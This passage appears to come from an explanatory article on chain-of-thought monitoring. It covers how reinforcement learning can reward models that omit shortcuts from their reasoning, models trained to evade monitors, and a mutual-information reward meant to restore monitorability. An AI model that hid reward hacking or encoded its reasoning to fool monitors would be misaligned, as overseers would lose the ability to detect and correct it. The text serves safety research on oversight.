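The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than an open shortcut, so some shortcuts may disappear. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention gets the highest reward, and reinforcement learning makes the most rewarded behaviour more common. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because some replies will leave out the shortcut by chance and training will reinforce them.

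A developer who reads only a model's chain of thought could not tell whether the model is being honest or leaving something out. To find out, the developer would also have to check the model's work.

Grading of this kind can also happen by accident. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company says a limited amount of its training had accidentally graded chains of thought, and that this affected released models. It corrected the faulty rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. The effect of such grading probably depends on how much of the training includes it and what it rewards, so this result is weak evidence about heavier grading.

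Korbak and colleagues describe several ways that training could still put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning even if developers avoided such accidents. A model uses many of the same weights to write its reasoning and its reply, so training the reply to look good may change the reasoning as well. A developer that penalizes models for length to save money may teach them to skip the steps a monitor needs. Using the monitor to improve training tasks can also make later models harder to monitor. If developers fix only the flaws it finds, the remaining flaws will tend to be those that models exploit without saying so, and later models will learn from tasks with those flaws.

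A very long course of reinforcement learning could also make the text harder to read, since a reward for correct answers does not reward clear English. In the early stages of this kind of training, however, chains of thought sometimes become more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined earlier reports of this improvement across several families of models. They found that it depended strongly on the training data, and that the diversity of the data was critical.

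Korbak and colleagues do not ask developers to promise never to train on the chain of thought. Rewarding good reasoning might make models considerably safer, and they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in safety. They also do not recommend showing the chain of thought to all users. Users could report problems, but companies would then be under pressure to make the text look respectable.

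### Rewarding informative reasoning

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it might also do the reverse. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the average, over many replies, of

log₂ [ p(y | x, c, z; θ) / p(y | x, c; θ) ]

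As before, z is the reasoning and y is the output. The fraction compares the output's probability for someone who has read the reasoning with its probability for someone who has not.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a request are unsafe. If the reasoning gives no hint of whether the answer will be safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is still 50% after reading it, and the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer's safety is 0. If the reasoning always reveals whether the answer will be safe, the mutual information is 1 bit. If a reader of the reasoning can predict this correctly 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

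Bakker and Anwar's scheme gives a model that is about to answer unsafely a higher reward if its reasoning makes this obvious. The main attraction of this reward is that it needs no monitor and no examples labelled good or bad, because a model trained against a monitor can learn to satisfy it instead of behaving better.

Researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents that had a similar effect. All three became easier to monitor. In models without these changes, the method helped monitors and probes predict unsafe replies and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning.

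The results are promising, but the reward does not cover everything a monitor needs. The model that switches to option C because a professor favours it could write "I will answer C" and then answer C. Its reasoning would predict the output perfectly without mentioning the professor. A private code that people can't understand could also carry just as much mutual information as readable text. The monitors in these experiments improved, so the models had evidently not invented such a code, but they might with far more training.

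The method also acts on propensity, as it can strengthen a model's habit of writing down what it is about to do. An operator needs that habit to monitor the easy changes in behaviour that a stray note or a long conversation can cause. But the training does not make writing necessary. A model that could solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything will still be able to, so the operator has to rely on the habit lasting.
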